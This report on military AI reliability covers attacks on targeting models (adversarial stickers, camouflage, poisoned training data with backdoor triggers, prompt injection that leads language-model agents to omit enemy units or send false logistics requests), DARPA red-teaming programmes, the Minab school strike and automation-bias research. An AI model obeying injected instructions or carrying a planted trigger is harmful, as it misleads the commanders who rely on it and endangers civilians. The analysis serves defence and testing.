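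Jamming can even hide the results of strikes. In 2024 a developer of targeting software told The Christian Science Monitor that his company could not always confirm strikes on video because so much electronic warfare equipment surrounded valuable targets. The company had delivered more than 10,000 of its systems, and he could say that three tanks were definitely destroyed, along with many logistics targets. If military units leave unconfirmed strikes out of their statistics, the published success rate mostly describes less heavily defended targets.

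In the fourth year of the war, Euromaidan Press wrote that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. The technology has clearly improved since then. In October 2026, NPR watched a Lupynis drone follow a moving car after the pilot had let go of the control stick, though the test involved one old car on a dirt road at a site the maker had picked.

### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

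A drone that needs no link must still recognise its target, and an opponent can change how a target looks without access to the software. Camouflage lowers the detector's score until the software no longer marks the target on the screen. Matviyuk estimates that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. This estimate concerns finding targets, so it does not contradict an 80 percent hit rate after lock-on. If software finds half of the vehicles in an area and drones hit 80 percent of those, six in ten vehicles are not hit.

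Drones also miss targets for reasons other than camouflage. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots spotted, even though the developers had trained the models on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, told the same outlet that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. In his demonstration, that number was the score shown beside each vehicle. Such a score can be far higher than the model's accuracy, as the US Air Force's experiment with a second sensor showed.

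Some countermeasures target what the model has learned. Ukraine says that AI guided some of the drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, after they lost contact with their pilots. Russia afterwards put tyres and different coats of paint on its aircraft. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War explained that a drone's software may then fail to match the aircraft with the cleaner image stored in the drone. She gave no figure for how often this works.

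Decoys can fool a detector that works properly. A good dummy launcher has the right shape, so the attacker's detector should give it a high score. The opponent needs to know only which targets the attacker values. Better image recognition may not help the attacker at all. The attacker needs a sensor that picks up something the dummy lacks, such as engine heat, or a person who notices that the launcher has not moved for a week.

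An adversarial pattern is calculated, using a model, to push that model's scores towards a wrong answer. It may look to a person like faint noise or an odd sticker. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA gives the example of a sticker on a tank that leads a model to overlook the tank or label it a school bus.

Patterns designed to fool an image-recognition model are much easier to use on a computer than outdoors. Someone who can edit the image file controls every number the model receives, whereas a printed pattern has to work in changing light, from different angles and through motion blur. A printed pattern can also be too small for the camera to capture. If a distant tank is 30 pixels long in the image, a sticker a tenth of its length is about three pixels long, which leaves almost no room for a pattern.

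The best-known physical experiment is reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their target model misread it as a speed limit sign in every lab image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) cites the experiment as a demonstration of the danger. However, the researchers had full access to the model, and a pattern works far more easily on a nearby sign that faces the camera than on a vehicle seen from a drone. The experiment proves that physical attacks can work, but it gives no usable estimate of how often they would fool an aerial detector.

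### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means tampering with the examples or labels a model learns from. The opponent must either gain access to that data, in a developer's network or a public dataset, or stage scenes that the other side will photograph. Crude poisoning makes the model worse overall, so ordinary tests have a fair chance of detecting it. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is harder to find. The model performs normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular marking, which makes it give the answer the opponent wants. The National Academies consider it intractable to test for every possible trigger.

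Poisoning training data can be an unreliable attack. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which simple changes to the training procedure made previously successful poisoned examples useless. Some labels were also more vulnerable than others. An attacker who cannot see how the developers train their model may therefore fail, and one laboratory success is weak evidence of how well poisoning works on average. The risk is greater for models that retrain continuously on live data. An opponent can feed such a model slightly stranger examples each time, until it accepts as normal what it should have flagged.

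War pushes developers to retrain models on operational data. Maven's team needed new images from Ukraine within days, and Lancelot says it trains its model partly on data harvested from the Russians. Each quick update gives an opponent another chance to influence the data. The National Academies call this an inherent trade-off of retraining on operational data that includes an adversary's input.

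### Injected instructions and hardware

Language-model agents are programs that read documents, call other software and act on the results. A language model receives its instructions and its source material as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in a web page or an intercepted message as if it came from the user. Researchers call an attack that exploits this prompt injection. The opponent only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, not access to the model. The agent might then leave an enemy unit out of a summary or send a false request to a logistics program. The harm depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do without a person's approval.

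Much of the adversarial testing of language models looks for harmful content, such as toxic text or misinformation from chatbots. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models that predict or plan physical actions, contrasts this with its own tests for functional failures, such as a faulty plan or a wrong judgement that a task has succeeded. These functional failures are closer to what a headquarters should worry about. Success rates measured on office assistants would be a poor substitute for tests of military agents, which read different documents and control different tools.

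An opponent can attack the computing hardware only by getting into the supply chain or physically close to the equipment. A tampered chip could stop working or corrupt the model's calculations, and a damaged sensor would give the model bad data. There is more public evidence of dependence on foreign or widely used parts than of sabotage. In October 2026 Ukrainian intelligence listed 37 foreign electronic components in Russia's Kometa navigation modules, 28 of them American, according to Militarnyi. Most Ukrainian developers run their drones' AI models on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer, Euromaidan Press reports. A flaw in such a widely used part could affect drones from many makers.

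### What GARD and SABER have tested

DARPA has run two programmes on attacks against AI. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), sought defences against broad categories of attack, because existing ones tended to stop only the specific attack they were designed for. DARPA planned to wind it down in fiscal 2024 and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. According to DefenseScoop, Turek said at an online CSIS event in 2024 that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against noise and physical patterns.

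The public results are mostly tools for other researchers. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical adversarial patches work against object detectors. The summary gives no success rates for the patches or the defences. In 2023, the National Academies found that defences designed for known attacks were not effective against new ones, and that models often performed worse in general as they became more robust.

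DARPA's second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), moved on to complete vehicles in realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. The agency therefore describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline and communication links.

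SABER uses a red team, a group that plays the opponent. Its 24-month plan is to combine physical attacks, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare, first against driverless ground vehicles and then against drones. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026) announced a separate two-year contract in May for physical attack techniques and field tests. Much of the work therefore lies ahead, and DARPA's assessment that the risks are largely unknown remains the best public summary.

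### The case for worrying about jammers first

Sceptics doubt that attacks on models deserve so much attention when cheaper methods work. The National Academies argue that ordinary threats, such as software flaws, insiders and weak networks, frequently dominate the new ones that AI brings. They also consider attacks that need unimpeded access to a model unlikely to be practical against air force systems with normal protections. Ukraine's experience also supports the sceptics' view. Jamming stops thousands of FPV drones, and nets and paint cost almost nothing. When only one drone in 200 used AI guidance, hardly anyone had a reason to study its model.

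The assumption about access is weaker for cheap drones than for aircraft on a guarded base. An attack drone ends its flight on enemy ground, sometimes intact. Lancelot's founder says his company has collected a lot of data from Russian ZALA attack drones. LB.ua reports that after the strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had used an AI system to choose its target. An opponent may not even need wreckage. The Kyiv Independent reports that much of Ukraine's vision software builds on free programs such as YOLOv8, which anyone can download. The National Academies themselves point out that an attack developed on an accessible model can also work on another.

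The sceptics are right about priorities today, because simple methods, unlike sophisticated ones, have measured effects in battle. But opponents will have more reason to attack the AI model as onboard guidance spreads, because jamming is much less useful against a drone that can finish its mission without a communications link.

### Why average accuracy does not limit the damage

Random errors fall on whatever inputs happen to come along, but an opponent can choose the inputs. Suppose a detector misses 50 of the 1,000 launchers in a test set, a miss rate of 5 percent. Of these launchers, 960 stand in the open, and the detector misses 12 of them. The other 40 are under a certain kind of net, and it misses 38. The average is

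0.96 × 1.25% + 0.04 × 95% = 5%

If the opponent puts every launcher under that net, the miss rate rises to 95 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. In general, a detector could miss every target under any condition that makes up 5 percent or less of its test set and still have an average miss rate of no more than 5 percent.

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, concludes that validating a model only in nominal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave once an adversary is present. This goes slightly too far, since a detector that does badly on vehicles in the open will hardly do better on hidden ones. But a good result in nominal conditions does not show that the model will work well against an adversary.

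Real opponents do not always find the worst case. Nets take time to set up, and a crew that has to drive off in a hurry may leave them behind. But an army can find a model's weaknesses without understanding the model. If netted launchers survive more often, crews will notice and use more nets, and the 5 percent figure will become less accurate the longer the detector is in service.

The right measure of risk also depends on how much harm a single failure can do. Shipp and colleagues ask when a percentage is the best measure and when one rare catastrophic event matters more. The average may be good enough for a detector that sorts photographs for analysts, but if a detector guards a ship against missiles, the crew needs to know how bad the worst case can be. Certified robustness is an attempt to establish this mathematically for limited changes to the input.

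### When every drone fails at once

Commanders often deal with unreliable weapons by sending several. If ten drones each fail independently 20 percent of the time, the probability that all ten fail is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose that all ten drones use the same model, that it works perfectly in ordinary conditions, and that the opponent has a countermeasure that defeats it on one mission in five. Each drone still fails 20 percent of the time, and on average eight of the ten succeed. But all ten fail together on one mission in five, about two million times as often as if they failed independently. This is common-mode failure, the failure of many units at once from one shared cause. Testers who fly one drone per mission would record a 20 percent failure rate in both cases and could not tell them apart.

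A mixture of causes is more realistic. If the countermeasure is present on 10 percent of missions, and each drone otherwise fails independently about 11 percent of the time, each drone's overall failure rate is again 20 percent. The probability of losing all ten is then about 10 percent, almost entirely because of the countermeasure. Sending twenty drones would leave that probability at about 10 percent.

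Drones from different factories can share a weakness. The Fourth Law's guidance module fits several drone models, El HuffPost reports, and many other drones use the same popular free software and standard computers. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, recommends relying on varied and independent types of data, so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system. Adding a second image-recognition model may not provide that independence, because a model trained on the same footage may miss the same painted aircraft. Adding a heat sensor to a camera works better, because paint that changes an aircraft's colours may do little to hide a warm engine, although the opponent can then try to hide the heat too.

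## How one error becomes a failed mission

A wrong output does no harm until somebody or something acts on it. There are usually several steps between a model and a weapon, and each can stop the error, pass it on, or make it look more certain than it was.

### From a wrong label to a wrong strike

In the earlier example, suppose the classifier labels the fuel truck under snow-covered trees a launcher, with a confidence of 0.8. The label goes to fusion software, which combines reports about the same place from different sources. Fusion can correct the error, for example if a heat sensor shows that the vehicle lacks a launcher's engine. It can also increase confidence in the wrong label by counting the same evidence twice.

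Suppose one vehicle in ten in this area is a launcher, so the odds before any report arrives are 1 to 9. A report that is nine times as likely to appear when the vehicle is a launcher as when it is not multiplies those odds by nine, making them even, or 50 percent. A second, independent report of the same strength raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But if the second report is only an analyst's summary of the first, it adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 50 percent. Software that doesn't record where each report came from will still show 90 percent because it counts the same evidence twice.

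The map on the operator's screen may show only a red symbol marked "launcher". The operator compares the symbol with the written summary beside it, finds that they agree, and approves the strike. An aircraft then hits the truck at the location it was given. If a real launcher was nearby, it is still there, and the aircraft has used up its bomb. Because of the wrong label, the strike has killed a truck driver and left the mission undone.

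### The arithmetic of a chain

The figures in this part are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose a strike needs five things to go right: current data, a correct label, sound fusion, a correct human decision and an accurate weapon. Each goes right 98 percent of the time, and a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all five go right is then

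0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

About one strike in ten fails, even though each component worked 98 percent of the time in its own test. For the whole chain to work 98 percent of the time, each component would have to work about 99.6 percent of the time.

Assuming independence makes only a modest difference here. The chain would work 98 percent of the time if the five failures always happened together and 90 percent if they never coincided, and every other pattern lies between those limits.

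Independence matters far more when the steps are checks, because one successful check is enough to stop an error. Suppose five reviewers examine each target, and each catches 90 percent of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, one in 100,000 wrong targets will get past all five. If they all rely on the same faulty record, one in ten may get past them. A staff that assumes independence without checking what each reviewer relies on can therefore underestimate the rate of missed errors by a factor of 10,000.

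Volume turns these rates into numbers of strikes. If a headquarters handles *N* targets a day, a share *e* of them is wrong, and the operator catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, then on average

wrong targets approved per day = N × e × (1 − c)

If a system picks 1,000 targets a day and 1 percent are wrong, it makes ten errors a day. An operator who catches nine in ten lets one through, and one who catches half lets five through. If the operator also mistakenly rejects 2 percent of the 990 correct targets, the force loses about 20 good strikes a day.

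The formula treats *c* as fixed, but it probably falls as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. If something similar happens to people who review targets, they can approve more wrong targets when the model is more accurate. For example, if the error rate halves to 0.5 percent but the operator's catch rate falls from 90 to 70 percent, the average number of wrong targets approved each day rises from 1 to 1.5.

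### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026 passed through several layers of review. Most public information about its causes comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Officials said in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

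The error seems to have started as an accurate record, from when the school building was still part of the Revolutionary Guard compound. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the school had been fenced off and had its own entrance by 2016, but the US targeting database kept listing the site as a Guard facility. A playground and sports markings had also become visible from above, and the school had its own website.

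According to Bloomberg's reporting on the inquiry, as The New Indian Express summarises it, an intelligence analyst identified some of the changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the old classification stayed in place for almost seven more years. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures that investigators found. No component had to malfunction for this to happen, since the analyst recorded the changes and the database returned the classification it held.

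According to the same Bloomberg account, Maven Smart System then helped to combine the intelligence and rank the targets, and intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders reviewed the site. Confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. These reviewers were like the five in the example above who share a faulty record. A lawyer's judgement on whether it is legal to strike a naval headquarters does not help if the building is a school.

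One safeguard might have caught the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people normally review such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. Former officials did not know whether anyone asked for one in this case. This safeguard is weak because the tool best able to find a change is used only after a person suspects one.

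### What part the software played

Accounts of the AI's role conflict. Bloomberg reports that investigators concluded over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Officials said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error.

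These statements are compatible, because the software may have done everything its maker promised while its users relied on a check that nobody had built. This gap is dangerous because people who believe a machine is checking a record's age have less reason to check it themselves. After the strike, Palantir developed tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. Whether these tools would have caught this error depends on which data they can read. A tool that consulted only the main database would have found a consistent entry that listed the site as military without qualification.

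The former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed people. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command had built up over decades, so no algorithm was needed to find it. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented it, and the school even appeared in Iranian business listings. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, who had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that the strike was almost certainly aimed at given coordinates and that AI was not the main problem.

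The evidence supports the officials' claim that the error came from people, who created the record and failed to correct it. But "humans, not AI" is an incomplete explanation, because the later reporting concerns how people used the software. It is also unclear what Maven did with this site. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public information shows whether the school was among them or entered the plan from the older list.

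A UN fact-finding mission examined the strike without help from Washington. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the base next door, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* contrasts this finding with earlier reports of outdated targeting data, but both can be true. A crew that believes a building is a naval facility also intends to hit it, and repeated hits on the same building are to be expected when accurate weapons are aimed using a wrong record.

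The UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, an indiscriminate attack caused by a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The State Department does not consider the findings credible.

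Early reports counted at least 175 dead, a figure that appears in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, while Iranian state media and officials long gave 168. In April the county prosecutor lowered the total to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its count is the best supported of these because researchers gathered the individual names from dozens of sources.

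### Tempo and the people who check

Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war began, which officials told Bloomberg left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The New Arab reports that, according to CNN's sources, analysts could not update all the records in time.

Suppose an independent check of one target, using a current image, an older one and a web search, takes half an hour. Checking a thousand targets would then take ten people working twelve-hour days a little over four days, or one person working the same hours about six weeks. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and Bloomberg reports that no member of it reviewed the Minab site. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent.

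Nobody can know whether a full team would have found the school, but its members would have started from a different question. An imagery specialist who receives a site labelled as a naval facility tends to check whether the image is consistent with that label, and an image of a building beside a naval base usually is. A civilian-harm specialist looks for signs of civilians, such as a playground. The two are therefore less likely to make the same error, which makes a civilian-harm specialist more useful than a second reviewer who asks the same question as the first.

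Haste was only part of the cause. The analyst's note had been in the wrong system since 2019, and nobody acted on it in those quieter years. But the correct information was easy to find once someone looked, and the faster tempo removed the last opportunity to correct the mistake. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, adding, "It was obviously old info."

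Software adds to the tempo even when all its outputs are right. Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and commanders decide how to use the time saved. If they shorten verification in proportion, the catch rate *c* is likely to fall as the number of targets *N* rises, and both changes increase the number of wrong strikes. If they use the saved time for verification instead, the same software can make strikes safer.

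### Patriot and Aegis

Armed forces had trouble with human checks on automated systems long before Maven. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose software classifies radar tracks and can launch missiles automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

The British military inquiry traced the Tornado's loss to several faults that coincided. The software classified the aircraft, based on its flight path, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad because they had to cover many missiles from around the world. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States,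 so the crew could not easily see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but included little on recognising false alarms.

After that, commanders restricted automatic fire. Scharre (2018), a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* how the second shootdown happened anyway. A Patriot unit saw a track that looked like a ballistic missile but was probably a false return, perhaps from interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers brought to "ready" but did not order them to fire. Because the system was still in automatic mode, making the launchers ready started the engagement, and the interceptors hit the F/A-18. People had formal control over firing but misunderstood what one of their own commands would do.

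The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. This is another case of the rare-target problem. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its thirteen alarms, or nearly a third, would have been friendly aircraft.

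The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job on ships, but the Navy organises the work differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two. Patriot practice leaned towards letting the machine act while people supervised, whereas Aegis crews keep active control for most purposes. An Aegis captain decides in advance which kinds of track the system may engage and how much of the engagement it may carry out alone, and the crew adjusts these settings as the situation changes. Fully automatic fire is available for attacks too fast for people to handle. Unlike the Patriot crew of 2 April, a crew that has argued over these settings knows what the system will do in each of them.

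The comparison is suggestive, but it is not a controlled test. A ship has its captain on board and its sensors and weapons under one command, while a Patriot battery belongs to a force spread over hundreds of kilometres. Aegis ships also did not face the same traffic in 2003 with the same missing equipment. Aegis was also involved in a fatal error in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members under stress reported it as descending towards the ship, which fitted their belief that it was an Iranian fighter. A rule that only tells operators to trust the machine less would have helped the Patriot crew, who accepted a wrong classification, but not the Vincennes crew, who misread correct data.

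### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it should be questioned. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or they may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* with students on a simple flight simulator. Students with a mostly reliable aid responded to only 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid responded to 97 percent of the same events. Minab resembles the second error, if the reporting is right that staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was current.

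Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an opponent. After their first answer, most versions of the task showed them a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, and varied how much testing that analyst or AI was said to have had. The experiment measured how often people changed their answer.

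People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Harder tasks and a description of the aid as highly competent also affected how much people relied on it. The result matters for armed forces because a short introductory course might move operators from the first group into the second, where they are impressed by the aid but know too little to question it. However, the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. They also had their knowledge of AI before the study, so the results do not prove what a course would do.

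More recent experiments test advice from language models, which comes with explanations. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to test questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the extra length did not improve the answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found with 308 participants that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

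Military Times reports that Claude, within Maven, drafted legal justifications for strikes. Such a draft may save a lawyer time, but if the target is wrong, the draft is a fluent argument for striking it, based on the same faulty record. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

Professional training offers only partial protection against AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the group given sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on the cases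 where both had sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points. The sample is small, but the participants were qualified, working in their own field and trained to evaluate AI output critically.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Participants scored about 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. The effect persisted under time pressure, and also when participants were both paid for correct answers and given feedback.

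On those figures, the assistant improves the average score if it is right more than about 38 percent of the time. A force could reasonably adopt a tool on that basis for work in which an error does about as much harm as a success does good. In strikes on buildings that may hold civilians, the harm outweighs the good, so the 15-point loss matters more than the average. These language-model experiments show that the tendency is common and persistent, but none involved trained targeting staff, so they do not give a value of *c* for any headquarters.

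### Trusting too little

Operators can also reject advice that is better than their own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They were more forgiving of a person's mistakes than of the algorithm's.

False alarms have a similar effect in the field. With the launcher detector described earlier, only about 15 percent of alerts are correct. An operator who has investigated a dozen false alarms may start to dismiss every alert, including the correct ones. If the operator ignores half the correct alerts, the force acts on only 45 of the 100 launchers, even though the detector found 90. A later review may then blame the software for missing launchers it had detected.

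Explaining why a system makes mistakes can lead people to trust it too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. Students who saw the detector make mistakes came to distrust it. When the researchers explained why it might err, trust and reliance rose again, even where the detector's performance did not warrant the increase. The students apparently took the explanation as reassurance. Operators need to learn which outputs are likely to be wrong, and a general account of why errors occur does not tell them that.

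### What helps people catch errors

Training has had mixed results. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, taught some participants about automation bias before a simulated flight. Those participants followed fewer wrong instructions, but they overlooked just as many problems that the aid failed to report. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. This is a concern for anyone who relies on a second operator as a check, since both people watched the same displays and could defer to the same machine. CSET recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of their units. These measures are sensible, but their effect on the catch rate has not yet been measured.

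Extra time helps when people have reason to use it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time were less anchored to an AI's wrong suggestions, so they proposed giving people more time on cases where the AI is least confident. This rule is efficient when confidence scores are informative. But it would not have flagged the school in Minab, because confidence in the classification was high. A staff would need to add other triggers, such as the age of the record or nearby homes.

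Changes to the interface have the clearest experimental support. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded a model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained visible inconsistencies. The equivalent for a target would be to show when an analyst last confirmed its classification and from which image. An entry that read "military, last confirmed 2013" instead of just "military" would have given people a reason to question it.

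In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that made people think for themselves, for example by committing to an answer before seeing the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A programme manager who chooses an interface by asking operators which one they prefer may therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through.

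Few headquarters know what share of errors their reviewers catch, but they could measure it as airport security does. Screening machines insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A targeting staff could insert wrong entries, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, as long as a separate team removed them all before approval. This test would measure *c* at both normal and wartime tempo. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which the work on visual search suggests would help them notice the real ones.

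## What testing before deployment can show

The official who approves a military AI system for service has to decide before it is deployed, using evidence from prepared data, simulators and test ranges. Developers and armed forces gather this evidence in stages, starting with the model alone and ending with a whole unit using it against a mock enemy. The later stages are more realistic, but each trial costs more, so testers run fewer.

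### From the model to the unit

In the United States, manuals set the requirements for testing and guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to a briefing by the Pentagon information centre CSIAC (2025). The main manual for AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers operational testing, in which real users try a system in realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit for combat. Two guidebooks from 2025 cover developmental testing, which is meant to find faults while engineers can still change the design.

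Testing starts with the model and its data. The manual distinguishes four sets of examples. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. The third, which developers and testers share, is for measuring the finished model. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It contains no examples from the other three and includes conditions unlike those in the training data.

Withholding the fourth set helps testers avoid a score inflated by luck. Suppose a developer builds twenty versions of a detector, each right 90 percent of the time, and tries them all on the same 100 pictures. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will probably score about 95 percent, and the developer will deliver that one. On new pictures it will be right about 90 percent of the time, like the others.

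A score also applies only to the copy of the model that was tested. Training twice on the same data can produce two different models, and compressing a model to fit a drone's computer can change it again. Under the manual, testers therefore consider the effects of compression in the next stage, when they run the model on its intended hardware with the other components. Some faults first appear at this stage. For example, an accurate detector may label a truck only after the drone has flown past it. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with how the system performs in operations.

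Developmental testing then examines the complete system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can change the output, the models are opaque, and developers alter them often, so a result from one test is hard to generalise. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and having them check that each requirement is testable.

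That second recommendation matters most for vehicles that act alone. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), requirements for such vehicles are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. For example, testers can't pass or fail a drone on "avoid obstacles" until someone decides how small an obstacle counts, at what speed and in what light. The guidebook also points out that removing the human operator shifts much of the responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

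Operational testing adds users to the evaluation. Under the manual, testers evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. Testers also assess workload and the quality of the instructions. Operational tests are the first in the sequence that could show how often operators miss the system's errors, which a score for the model alone cannot show. Related tests of whether the system can survive attack must include poisoned data and attempts to deceive the model.

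DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, calls for greatly reducing, if not eliminating, the separation between the contractor's tests, developmental tests and operational tests, and announces an overhaul of the manuals. Pooling the results would give evaluators more trials for the same money. But a flight in good weather, prepared by the maker's engineers, is weaker evidence about combat than a flight by a tired crew under jamming, so evaluators who pool the results need to know the conditions of each flight.

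### How many successful trials are enough

Suppose a drone fails with probability *p* on each trial, and its trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want this probability to be small if *p* is unacceptably high, because otherwise a bad drone could easily pass by luck. If they want confidence *C*, they choose *n* so that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

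Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative, gives the smallest sufficient number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

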